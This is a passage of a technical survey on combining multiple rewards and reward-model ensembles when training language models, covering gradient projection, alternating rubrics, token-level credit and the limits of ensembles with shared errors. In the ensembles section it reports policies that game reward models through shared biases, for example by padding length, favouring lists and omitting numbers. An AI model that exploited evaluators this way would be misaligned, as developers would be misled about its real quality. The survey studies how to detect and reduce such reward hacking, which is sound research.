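Separate value estimates did little on their own. PCGrad without priorities helped on the standard tasks but did 65% worse than PPO on throwing. The gains on the harder tasks came from the priority rule, which encodes the designer's judgement about which rewards matter most. The 41.2% figure is an average of 79.7% for running and 2.6% for throwing.

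### Projection in language models

Tests on language models have been less encouraging. In Lu and Jiang's comparison, rules that combine gradients did not reliably prevent interference. The gradients seldom conflicted, so projection had little to remove.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, trained a model to pick out and explain technical terms in an online shop's product descriptions. Their method uses a projection that gives basic quality priority over user preferences. Adding only this projection to GRPO raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.6% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%. A second component limits how far an update can move along each axis. Adding it to GRPO without the projection raised completeness to 90.2% and accuracy to 72.8%.

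It's unclear what the projection contributed even to the small change. In the paper's formula, the projection builds perpendicular axes from the gradients, expresses their sum in those axes and converts the result back. Without the limits, this returns the original sum. The difference may come from implementation details that the formula omits, or from variation between training runs.

### Taking turns

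Training on one evaluator at a time avoids adding evaluators' scores together within a training step. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied this to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health prompts with criteria written by experts. They sorted the criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each pass through the training prompts, the judge scored responses on only one class.

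ARL-RR outperformed a weighted sum of all the criteria with each of four Qwen3 models. Averaged over five runs, the score rose from 0.556 to 0.576 for the smallest model and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest.

Lan and colleagues explain the gain by the variance of the rewards. Suppose each class score has variance σ² and the correlation between any two classes is below ρ. The variance of their weighted average is then below

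σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σβ²]

where the βs are the classes' shares of the total weight. With five equal shares and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 0.6σ², because highs on one class partly cancel lows on another. In samples of 16 responses per prompt, the full rubric had a variance of 0.10 and the single classes had variances of 0.16 to 0.20. The researchers argue that the narrower spread makes it harder for training to tell good responses from mediocre ones.

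This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking every reward by the same factor has no effect. Averaging can still change which responses score highest. A response that is accurate but incomplete gets a middling average, whereas alternating training reinforces it during the accuracy turn and discourages it during the completeness turn. Another possible explanation is that high scores on an easy class can't make up for low scores on a hard one during the hard one's turn. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

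The scores also depend heavily on the judge. In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B both supplied the rewards and graded the results. When the researchers trained with a smaller judge, the alternating policy scored 0.84 under that judge but only 0.66 under Qwen3-32B. The weighted-sum policy scored 0.85 and 0.63. The main results might shrink in the same way under a judge that was not used in training.

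Training in turns requires choosing an order instead of weights. With the 4-billion-parameter model, randomly chosen orders averaged 0.712. Lan and colleagues then tried each class on 30% of the data before every turn and continued with the best, which raised the score to 0.746. The search gave every class three of the 15 turns, so only the order had changed. For this model, choosing the order this way improved the score more than switching from summing to taking turns did.

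Short turns don't fully separate the scores either. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) points out that most optimisers use momentum, so each step includes a running average of earlier gradients. If the scores alternate at every step, one score's gradient still affects the next score's update. With turns as long as those in ARL-RR, this matters only just after each switch.

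### Sending each reward to its tokens

GRPO and GDPO give every token in a response the same advantage, even if an evaluator checked only a few of them. If a database query is well formed but uses ≥ where it should use >, the penalty for the wrong result also falls on the correct parts of the query. MRTPO, a method from Zhai and colleagues, directs most of the penalty to the faulty comparison.

To find the relevant tokens, MRTPO runs the policy over its own finished response again. The prompt now includes the information that each evaluator uses, such as the required format, an error message or the reference answer. Then it leaves out one evaluator's information and repeats the run. If the omission changes the policy's prediction at a token, that token is relevant to that evaluator. With relevance q and an average relevance q̄ over the response, the token's share of the advantage is

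0.5 + 0.5 × q/q̄

A token with three times the average relevance gets a weight of 2, and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward has the same overall influence on the response as under GDPO.

For database queries, average accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 71.6% under GDPO to 73.2% with a separate set of token weights for each reward. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens lowered it to 71.0%, which is good evidence that it matters which tokens get the credit. One set of weights shared by all rewards gave 72.6%, slightly less than separate sets. On instruction following, where each prompt had five to thirteen rewards, accuracy on a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints rose by 2.4 points with one model and 3.2 with another.

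In tool calling, MRTPO ended with results close to GDPO's but learned the format much sooner. After ten training steps, the model trained with MRTPO produced the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO and 4% under GRPO. The format check depends on a few tags, and those tags get only a small part of its advantage when that advantage is spread over the whole response.

This method corrects misplaced credit, but it doesn't resolve real trade-offs. It can't assign a reward for length to particular tokens, for example, because length depends on every token. Zhai and colleagues tested it only with programs as evaluators, so it's not clear how well it works with a rubric judge.

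*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates credit by having the model respond twice. The model first describes an image, reasons and answers a question about it. It then tries to answer again from its own description, without the image. A correct second answer earns the description a reward, and the two attempts have separate advantages until the final loss adds them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 52.2% over seven benchmarks, against 50.7% for training on the answer alone. The comparison shows that the additional reward helped, but not whether the separation did, because no run simply added the two rewards.

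### Faster learning and exploration

Theory gives another reason to expect faster learning from several rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be More Efficient with Multiple Rewards*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2023) studied algorithms that try actions repeatedly and discard any action clearly worse than another. The number of trials needed grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two actions' average rewards. Suppose one reward puts a bad action 0.1 below the best and another puts it 0.5 below. An algorithm that uses both rewards can discard the action after about a twenty-fifth of the trials it would need with the first reward alone. The paper proved bounds that depend on the largest gap among the rewards, both for single choices and for small sequential problems.

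The result assumes that the rewards agree on the best policy. If they conflict, the same shortcut could discard a long correct answer because it is clearly worse on brevity. Dann and colleagues proved that, for single choices, their approach still finds a policy that is good across all the rewards, but the case for speed is strongest when the rewards measure one goal in different ways.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues studied competing needs in *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds* (2023). Their simulated agents had to keep several bodily variables, comparable to food and water, near healthy levels. One kind of agent learned from a single measure of overall success. The other had a separate module for each need, which estimated the value of every action for that need alone. This agent added the modules' estimates together only when it chose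 an action, and took the one with the highest sum.

The modular agents needed less imposed randomness to explore, because different needs took them to different places. They also coped better when the environment changed and as the number of needs grew. These benefits may not carry over to language models, because the experiments used small simulated worlds and modules that learned separately, while evaluators that train one language model all change the same network.

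### Memory and computation

Training on a plain sum of the scores computes one gradient per update. PCGrad and MGDA need a gradient for each score, and each gradient contains a number for every parameter. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so gradients for five scores take 70. Some implementations reduce computation by computing gradients only for the last layer that the tasks share. The table shows measured training times.

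| Method and setting | Source | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop, 50 robot-arm tasks | Kurin and colleagues | about 15 hours | more than a week |
| MGDA, two translation tasks | Xin and colleagues | 11.5 steps a second | 4.8 steps a second |
| GCR-PPO, slowest case | Munn and colleagues | – | 54% longer |
| Two responses per image question | Li, Yu and colleagues | 10.5 hours | 13 hours |
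| Token-level credit | Zhai and colleagues | – | 10–20% longer per step |
| Taking turns, 4-billion-parameter model | Lan and colleagues | 260 seconds a step | 120 seconds a step |

Taking turns is faster because the judge reads only part of the rubric at each step, although searching for a good order takes up some of the time saved. Token-level credit adds little computation because it reruns a response only for rewards that vary within the group. The extra time needed for separate gradients depends mostly on how many there are. Kurin and colleagues found that PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum on the face dataset, which has 40 tasks, but only 30% slower on a street-scene dataset with two tasks.

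A developer could also use the extra computation for a larger model. Xin and colleagues made their translation model four times as deep and trained it on a plain weighted sum. It ran at 5.5 steps a second, slightly faster than the original model with MGDA. It also improved the trade-off between the two languages at every weighting, which none of the specialised methods had done.

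## Ensembles, shared errors and whether evaluators are independent

Some evaluators measure different things, such as a robot's rewards for running and for saving energy. Developers also train several reward models to judge the same quality, so any disagreement between them comes from error. They combine the models' scores in an ensemble, hoping that when one model overrates a response, the others won't. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

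### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If k reward models give a response the scores R₁ to Rₖ, the combined score is one of these:

- Mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
- Worst case: the lowest of R₁ to Rₖ
- Uncertainty-weighted: R̄ − λV

V is the variance of the k scores, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The table applies the rules to two responses, with λ = 0.5.

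| Scores from three models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| 4.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.17 | 1.0 | 0.81 |

The mean ranks the second response first because of a single high score. If that score is a mistake, training on the mean will teach the policy to repeat whatever caused it. The other two rules rank the first response first. The worst-case rule protects against overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it ignores the other members' scores.

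The uncertainty-weighted score of 0.81 is lower than any of the three scores behind it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain why. They derive a more general score,

−β × log(average of exp(−Rᵢ/β))

by imagining an adversary who can shift weight between the members to make the response look bad, and who pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. With β = 1, the adversary leaves only 1.5% of the weight on the score of 4.5, and the combined score is 1.39. As β grows, shifting weight becomes too expensive and the formula approaches the mean. As β shrinks, it approaches the worst case. The uncertainty-weighted rule, with λ = 1/(2β), matches this formula exactly when the scores follow a normal distribution, which is symmetric. It therefore treats one surprisingly high score as evidence that the true value could be just as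 far below the mean, even though no member gave such a score.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty as β, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in some runs, λ would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best when selecting among finished responses. The KL penalty and the penalty weighted by λ guard against different things, and Hahami and colleagues accept that they may need different values.

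The worst-case rule also requires the members' scores to be on a common scale. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one member might score every response to a prompt five points lower than the others. The worst-case rule would then always use that member's score and ignore the rest. The shift doesn't change how the mean ranks the responses, because it is the same for all of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

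### What the early experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on those labels. The five members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

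They first tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. With n as high as 12,500, ensembles raised the final score from the large model by up to about 30% over single reward models when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules did not. In PPO, these two rules reduced overoptimisation and needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the policy's final quality.

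The test favoured ensembles in one respect. The flipped labels were random, and the same model supplied the labels and graded the results, so a bias in its judgement could never count as an error.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied the reward models more. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each model five times for each task. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. In summarisation, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

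Reward model ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. The largest reward models were used to select the best of several summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the selections with the untuned policy's summaries. A single model's selections won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 90% for five with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with separately pretrained ensembles.

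These results were less favourable to conservative rules. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the researchers found the worst-case rule inferior overall. Conservative rules had a slight advantage only with smaller reward models in summarisation. This may help explain the difference from Coste and colleagues, whose main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters. Smaller models make more erratic errors, which are the kind that a penalty on disagreement can catch.

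### Errors that every member makes

Ensembles did not prevent all reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five behaviors that policies learned even when trained on ensembles of separately pretrained reward models. A policy trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Policies trained for good summaries doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes. The ensembles didn't flag these behaviors because all their members rewarded them.

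Pretraining helps explain why, because a reward model scores responses using features that the network learned mostly before it was trained on human preferences. The preference data often doesn't determine which features matter. If people tend to choose thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, then both thoroughness and length predict their choices. Models with the same pretraining start with the same features, so they are likely to settle on the same shortcut, such as rewarding length. Separate pretraining makes this less likely, but the models in this experiment still learned from the same kind of text and the same human comparisons.

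Training makes shared errors more important. A response that exploits a flaw in only one member of the ensemble gets low scores from the others, so the combined reward stays modest, but one that exploits a flaw in all of them gets a high reward. The policy therefore learns to exploit the shared errors and moves towards responses unlike any in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty on such responses, because all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

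Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a simple formula. Suppose each member's error is c + u, where c is common to all J members and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

If the common error c and each member's individual error both have variance 1, a single member's total error has variance 2. Averaging four members reduces this to 1.25, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01, but adding members never brings it below 1. Disagreement between members doesn't depend on c. If the variance of c rose from 1 to 10, the four members would disagree exactly as much as before, so an uncertainty penalty based on their disagreement would not change.

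No analysis of the members' scores alone can reveal an error that all the members share. If every member adds two points to any answer with a list, their scores are identical to those of accurate judges in a world where lists really are worth two more points. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that only outside evidence or an extra assumption can separate the two cases. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce, provided that the members' errors are unbiased. They also show that reward hacking persists if the members share errors.

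Outside evidence also contains errors. If a developer measures each ensemble member's error by subtracting a trusted judge's score from the member's score, any mistake by the judge appears in every member's measured error and looks just like an error the members share. Two trusted judges with independent mistakes would solve this in principle. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate judges, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school-level maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, which have no answer key, the two judges tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

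### How many independent judges a panel contains

When the members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the mean of J members is as accurate as the mean of this many independent ones:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With J = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 1.6. It can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however large the panel is. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5 for a panel of four actual reward models.

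They also worked out how searching for high scores increases the danger. If the errors have thin tails, the expected amount by which the best-scoring of K responses overstates its quality is at most

√(2v × log K)

plus any constant error for the prompt, where v is, roughly, the variance of the mean's error. By this bound, four members with an effective size of 1.6 allow as much overstatement in a search through 256 responses as one member allows in a search through 32. Best-of-n searches routinely reach such numbers, and reinforcement learning can search much further.

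*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The first five alone were worth about 2.0.

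A majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems.

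The best single judge was as good as the panel on this task and better on two similar ones, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. That comparison is slightly unfair to panels, since Kohli identified the best judge using the correct labels, which a developer may not have. Some of the shared "errors" may also be reasonable readings, because a third of the items were those people disagreed on most. But the result also held when the judges chose between pairs of responses on RewardBench, a test for reward models, where the effective number was 2.0. Kohli also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

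Kohli measured the panel on existing items, when no policy was being trained against it. The effective number would probably be lower during training, because training reinforces responses that all the judges overrate.

Better merging rules recovered little of the loss. The established methods Kohli tried, which give more weight to reliable judges, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Afrin and Shihab found something similar when they used five reward models to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 maths problems. At least one solution was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for the worst-case rule and 7.5% for the best single model. None of the six rules they tried was reliably better than the mean. The ensemble beat its average member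 by 2.8 percentage points and overstated the quality of its choices much less. The solutions came from a very small model, and only about 3% of its attempts were correct, so the test could have missed modest differences between rules.

### Cheaper ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less of both, such as one shared network with several scoring layers, or one network with several small sets of added parameters. They do this by making the members share more of the network, which is also a source of shared errors.

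Ramé and colleagues introduced an alternative in 2024, weight-averaged reward models (WARM). The developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network and averages their parameters into one model, which takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. The models must remain similar enough for the average to work, so WARM relies on the shared pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found to limit diversity. Hahami and colleagues point out that WARM also loses the spread between the members' scores, so the developer can't use that spread to identify doubtful responses.

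*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model instead of an ensemble. It uses the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final score, and treats a response as uncertain if its list is unlike those of the training examples. This could catch unfamiliar responses on which an ensemble agrees. But it can't separate a good response from a bad one if the network computes the same list for both.

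Zhang and colleagues also apply the worst case to whole reward functions instead of to each response separately. Suppose one reward model gives response X a 3 and response Y a 1, a second gives X a 1 and Y a 3, and both give response Z a 1.5. Taking the lowest score for each response gives X and Y a 1, so Z ranks first, even though neither model gives both X and Y a 1. A policy that writes X half the time and Y half the time averages 2 under either model, which is better than Z's 1.5. Taking the worst case after averaging over the policy's responses is therefore less pessimistic. They reported better results than with standard PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties, including in comparisons that involved human judges.

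GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which creates a further problem when scores are uncertain. If noise in the reward model gives three equally good responses 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9, they get the same advantages as if the scores had been 5, 6 and 4. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) identifies this as a cause of reward hacking, because the normalisation doesn't account for how reliable each score is. The paper incorporates estimates of the reward model's uncertainty into training and reports that this reduces reward hacking.

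### Whether differently named scores are separate

A reward vector avoids these problems only if its entries measure what their names suggest. A developer who sees high scores for helpfulness, correctness and honesty might treat them as three independent pieces of evidence when they amount to only one.

Human ratings of different qualities can also share errors. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers who rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character gave ratings that agreed too closely to be separate judgements. He called this the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person influences every rating. An annotator who likes an answer may similarly mark it up for both honesty and clarity, and a reward model trained on those marks will learn the correlation. But correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect, because good answers often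 are both honest and clear.

ArmoRM is a widely used reward model that predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started with an existing reward model that gave a single score, froze its network, and added a layer that predicts the ratings from the network's internal features. A second, small network sets the weight of each rating based on the prompt, so safety can count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when a user wants help with maths.

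Most of the 19 ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. This stops the policy from raising every score just by writing more. But it also removes credit when a longer answer is better because it is longer, and the correlation may not stay at zero once the policy's responses change.

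The finished model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a reward model with about 40 times as many parameters. These results show that the combined score predicts which response is better, but not that each of the 19 ratings measures the quality it is named after, because the weights can compensate for ratings that overlap or measure the wrong quality.

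A 2026 audit of ArmoRM's individual ratings found that helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94 across 1,600 responses. On 800 comparisons from Anthropic's data, the helpfulness rating agreed with the annotators only 43% of the time. The data includes comparisons about harmlessness, on which a reward model trained only for helpfulness does worse than chance, so the low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the rating fails to measure helpfulness.

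A better test uses pairs of responses that differ mainly in one quality. The audit built such pairs from a dataset in which people had rated each response on five qualities. When two responses differed clearly in verbosity and little in anything else, ArmoRM's verbosity rating was higher for the wordier one 95% of the time. On the equivalent pairs for helpfulness, its helpfulness rating was higher for the more helpful response only 67% of the time. Some ratings therefore match their names better than others, and a developer has to test them on pairs like these to find out which.

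The audit suggests that the overlap between ratings comes from pretraining, but the network had also learned to predict people's overall preferences before Wang and colleagues froze it. That training favors features that track general quality, whatever makes the quality high, and could have blurred distinctions that the pretrained network made. Comparing the same 19 ratings on the network before and after preference training would help show how much each stage contributed to the overlap.

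#### Conflicts inside the reward model

Qualities can also interfere with one another while a reward model learns them. In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measure this by training a reward model on all the qualities in a dataset, then training a separate copy further on each quality alone. They record how much accuracy each copy loses on the other qualities, square the losses and average them. If extra training on depth lowers accuracy on conciseness by four points but doesn't lower it on the four other qualities, depth contributes 16/5, or 3.2. Gains count as zero, so they can't offset the losses.

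They then built a dataset meant to have little of this conflict. GPT-4 proposed 37 qualities from a sample of comparisons and reduced them to six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. It scored every pair of responses on all six, and each pair was assigned to the quality on which the two responses differed most. This should make the qualities easier for a reward model to tell apart, but it doesn't make them easier for a policy to satisfy together, since a deeper answer usually still needs more words.

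### Overall scores and separate ratings trained together

Separate ratings can also improve a single overall score. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs. They trained one to give an overall score, using a large set of comparisons, and the other to rate qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, using a smaller dataset. They then tested how well policies did on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data.

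They first tried training two separate reward models, one for the overall score and one for the ratings, and averaging the results. In PPO this resisted reward hacking better than two existing methods. In best-of-n sampling it did worse than the overall score alone, because the ratings model had less data to learn from and its errors made the average worse. With the shared network, both problems disappeared. Policies did better with it than with any of the other methods, and the overall score alone worked about as well as its average with the ratings.

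The benefit therefore came mainly from training. To predict the ratings, the network had to learn features that distinguish one kind of good answer from another, and it could then use those features to compute the overall score. Training on the comparisons also improved its predictions of the ratings. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter network trained this way outperformed one with 70 billion parameters.

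The paper's theorem guarantees a reasonably high average rating when the overall score is high, assuming the two are positively correlated. This assumption is plausible for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but less so for qualities that conflict. Even where it holds, a good average can hide a very low safety rating. A developer who keeps only the overall score can also no longer see or change the trade-off between qualities.

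### Learning how to merge judges

A developer can fit weights to examples of the desired verdict instead of choosing them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten language-model judges score 2,000 answers, each judge on a different quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. A large language model playing one of 14 people, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, gave each answer an overall score. They trained small models to predict that score from the ten judges' scores.

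| Way of merging | Share of variation in the overall score explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35% |
| Mean of ten judges | 50% |
| Linear formula fitted to the data | 54% |
| Small neural network | 58% |

Learned merging helped more with these judges than with Kohli's, probably because the ten judges assessed different qualities, so learning which ones mattered could help. Kohli's nine judges all answered the same question and mostly made the same mistakes, which no choice of weights can correct.

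Much of the unexplained variation came from differences between the simulated people. A learned formula explained about 70% of the variation when it predicted the average of all 14 scores for each answer, instead of the score from one person chosen at random. The average is easier to predict because it hides the disagreement between people, as pooling annotators' comparisons also does.

The learned formulas were also more robust than the mean when the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for instance by making some judges too generous. This advantage may matter less when training with GRPO, which already cancels any amount that a judge adds equally to every response's score.

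The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions, but harmlessness may still matter to people. If few of the 2,000 answers were harmful, the harmlessness scores would barely vary and so would do little to improve the fit. A policy trained on the resulting formula could then become more harmful while losing almost no reward. The fitted weights reflect what distinguished the answers in the data, and a policy in training soon writes different kinds of answers. The simulated people add another risk, since a language model playing 14 roles may miss the same problems as the language models that act as judges.

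### Rules for errors and rules for trade-offs

How to treat the scores of 4.5, 1.0 and 1.0 depends on what the three evaluators measure. If all three judge correctness, the 4.5 is probably a mistake, and a rule that discounts it keeps the policy from learning to exploit it. If they judge correctness, brevity and tone, all three scores may be accurate. In that case, the answer is very good on correctness and poor on the other two, and discounting the 4.5 ignores a real merit.

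The uncertainty-weighted rule can go further wrong in the second case. Suppose one answer scores 2 on all three qualities, and another scores 6 on correctness and 2 on the others. The second answer is at least as good on every quality, but its mean is 3.33 and its variance is 3.56, so with λ = 0.5 it gets 1.56, below the first answer's 2. Training would discourage the policy from becoming much more correct unless it also became briefer and improved its tone. The worst-case rule gives both answers 2, so it doesn't reward the improvement.

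Averaging has the opposite weakness, because a high score from one evaluator can make up for low scores from others. Developers often want that when the evaluators measure correctness and brevity. But when three models all measure correctness, an erroneously high score from one that the policy has exploited can outweigh accurate low scores from the other two. Small, independent errors do less harm because they partly cancel, which may be why the mean did as well as more cautious rules in several of the experiments.

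A developer with several evaluators for each quality can use both kinds of rule. Suppose three models score correctness and three score brevity. The developer can combine the correctness scores with a cautious rule, do the same for brevity, and then trade the two results off with stated weights. Putting all six scores into one cautious rule would penalise a long but correct answer as if its length were evidence that the correctness scores were wrong.

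Error is harder to separate from differences in taste when people who rate the same answer for helpfulness make different mistakes and also want different things from an assistant. If the developer treats all their disagreement as error and penalises it, the policy will avoid answers that some users value highly and others dislike. If the developer treats it all as a difference in taste and averages the ratings, the policy can gain reward from the raters' mistakes. Asking the same people to rate the answer again, or to explain their ratings, can help to distinguish error from taste.

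## Training many policies and choosing the trade-off afterwards

If a model's users want different things from it, no single set of weights will suit them all. Multi-objective reinforcement learning addresses this by training several policies with different trade-offs, so that someone can pick one after seeing each policy's scores.

### Reasons to wait

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give an example in which nobody knows the weights in advance. A city wants its transport system to cut both travel time and pollution, and it pays for pollution with credits whose price changes constantly. Working out a new plan every day might take too long. If the city has already worked out the best plan for every possible price, it only has to look up the right one.

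Sometimes the weights never become known. A planning committee may be unable to agree on the value of a beautiful view that a new train line might spoil, but its members can still choose between finished plans. Roijers and colleagues point out that people often find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives.

Practitioners usually adjust a scalar reward until the resulting behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that this process stops at the first acceptable policy, even if a far better one was available. They cite two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better policies.

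They also raise two familiar objections from the dispute over scalar reward, that engineers end up making trade-offs for other people and that a single number makes mistakes harder to diagnose. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. A single value estimate might show only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451 points. With separate estimates, the owner might see that swerving would have raised the risk of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points, and could then say whether the robot misjudged that risk or gave it too much weight.

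### Coverage sets

A utility function turns a list of scores into one number that represents how much a user values those scores. A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every utility function the user might have. If the utility is always a weighted sum of the scores, the set is called a convex coverage set.

| Policy | Correctness | Brevity | Share of weight on correctness for which it is best |
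|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9 | 1 | Above 62.5% |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| Brief | 3 | 7 | None |
| Terse | 1 | 9 | Below 37.5% |

All four policies are on the Pareto front, but the convex coverage set needs only three, because the brief policy doesn't rank first under any weighted sum of the scores. A coin toss between the balanced and terse policies also beats the brief one on both scores, with averages of 3.5 and 7.5. So if randomising is allowed and only averages matter, the three policies and their mixtures are enough for any utility function that never falls when a score rises. Roijers and colleagues conclude that developers need the whole Pareto front only when the utility may be non-linear and the policy must not randomise. Medicine is one such case, since patients may object to a coin toss deciding their treatment.

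### The utility of the average and the average utility

With a non-linear utility, it matters whether the developer averages the scores first or applies the utility first. If r is the list of scores from one use of the policy, u is the utility function and E stands for the average, the two quantities are

utility of the average scores = u(E[r])

average utility of the scores = E[u(r)]

Suppose the utility is the lower of two scores. One policy gets (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and another always gets (4, 4).

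| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Sure result | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The coin toss is better by the first measure and worse by the second. With a weighted sum, the two measures always agree.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, the average matters because early days make up for late ones, but each journey matters separately if the employer fines every late arrival.

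Most users of a language model are in the second position, because they read one answer and gain nothing from someone else's better answer. A developer's computing bill, however, depends on the average length of all answers. The methods in earlier sections differ in the same way. The minimum rule and the gates apply to each response, so training on them maximises average utility, while the multiplier method constrains average brevity across a batch.

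This also affects which policies belong in the set. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines a separate coverage set for each measure. A Pareto front based on average scores would discard the policy with a sure result of (4, 4), because the other policy's average of (5, 5) dominates it, even though the sure result is better for anyone who gets only one outcome.

### Value-function interference

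Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the future reward from each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. With several scores, the estimate is a list of averages, one for each score, and the algorithm applies the utility function to that list. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) show in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that this can lead to the wrong choice, a problem they call value function interference.

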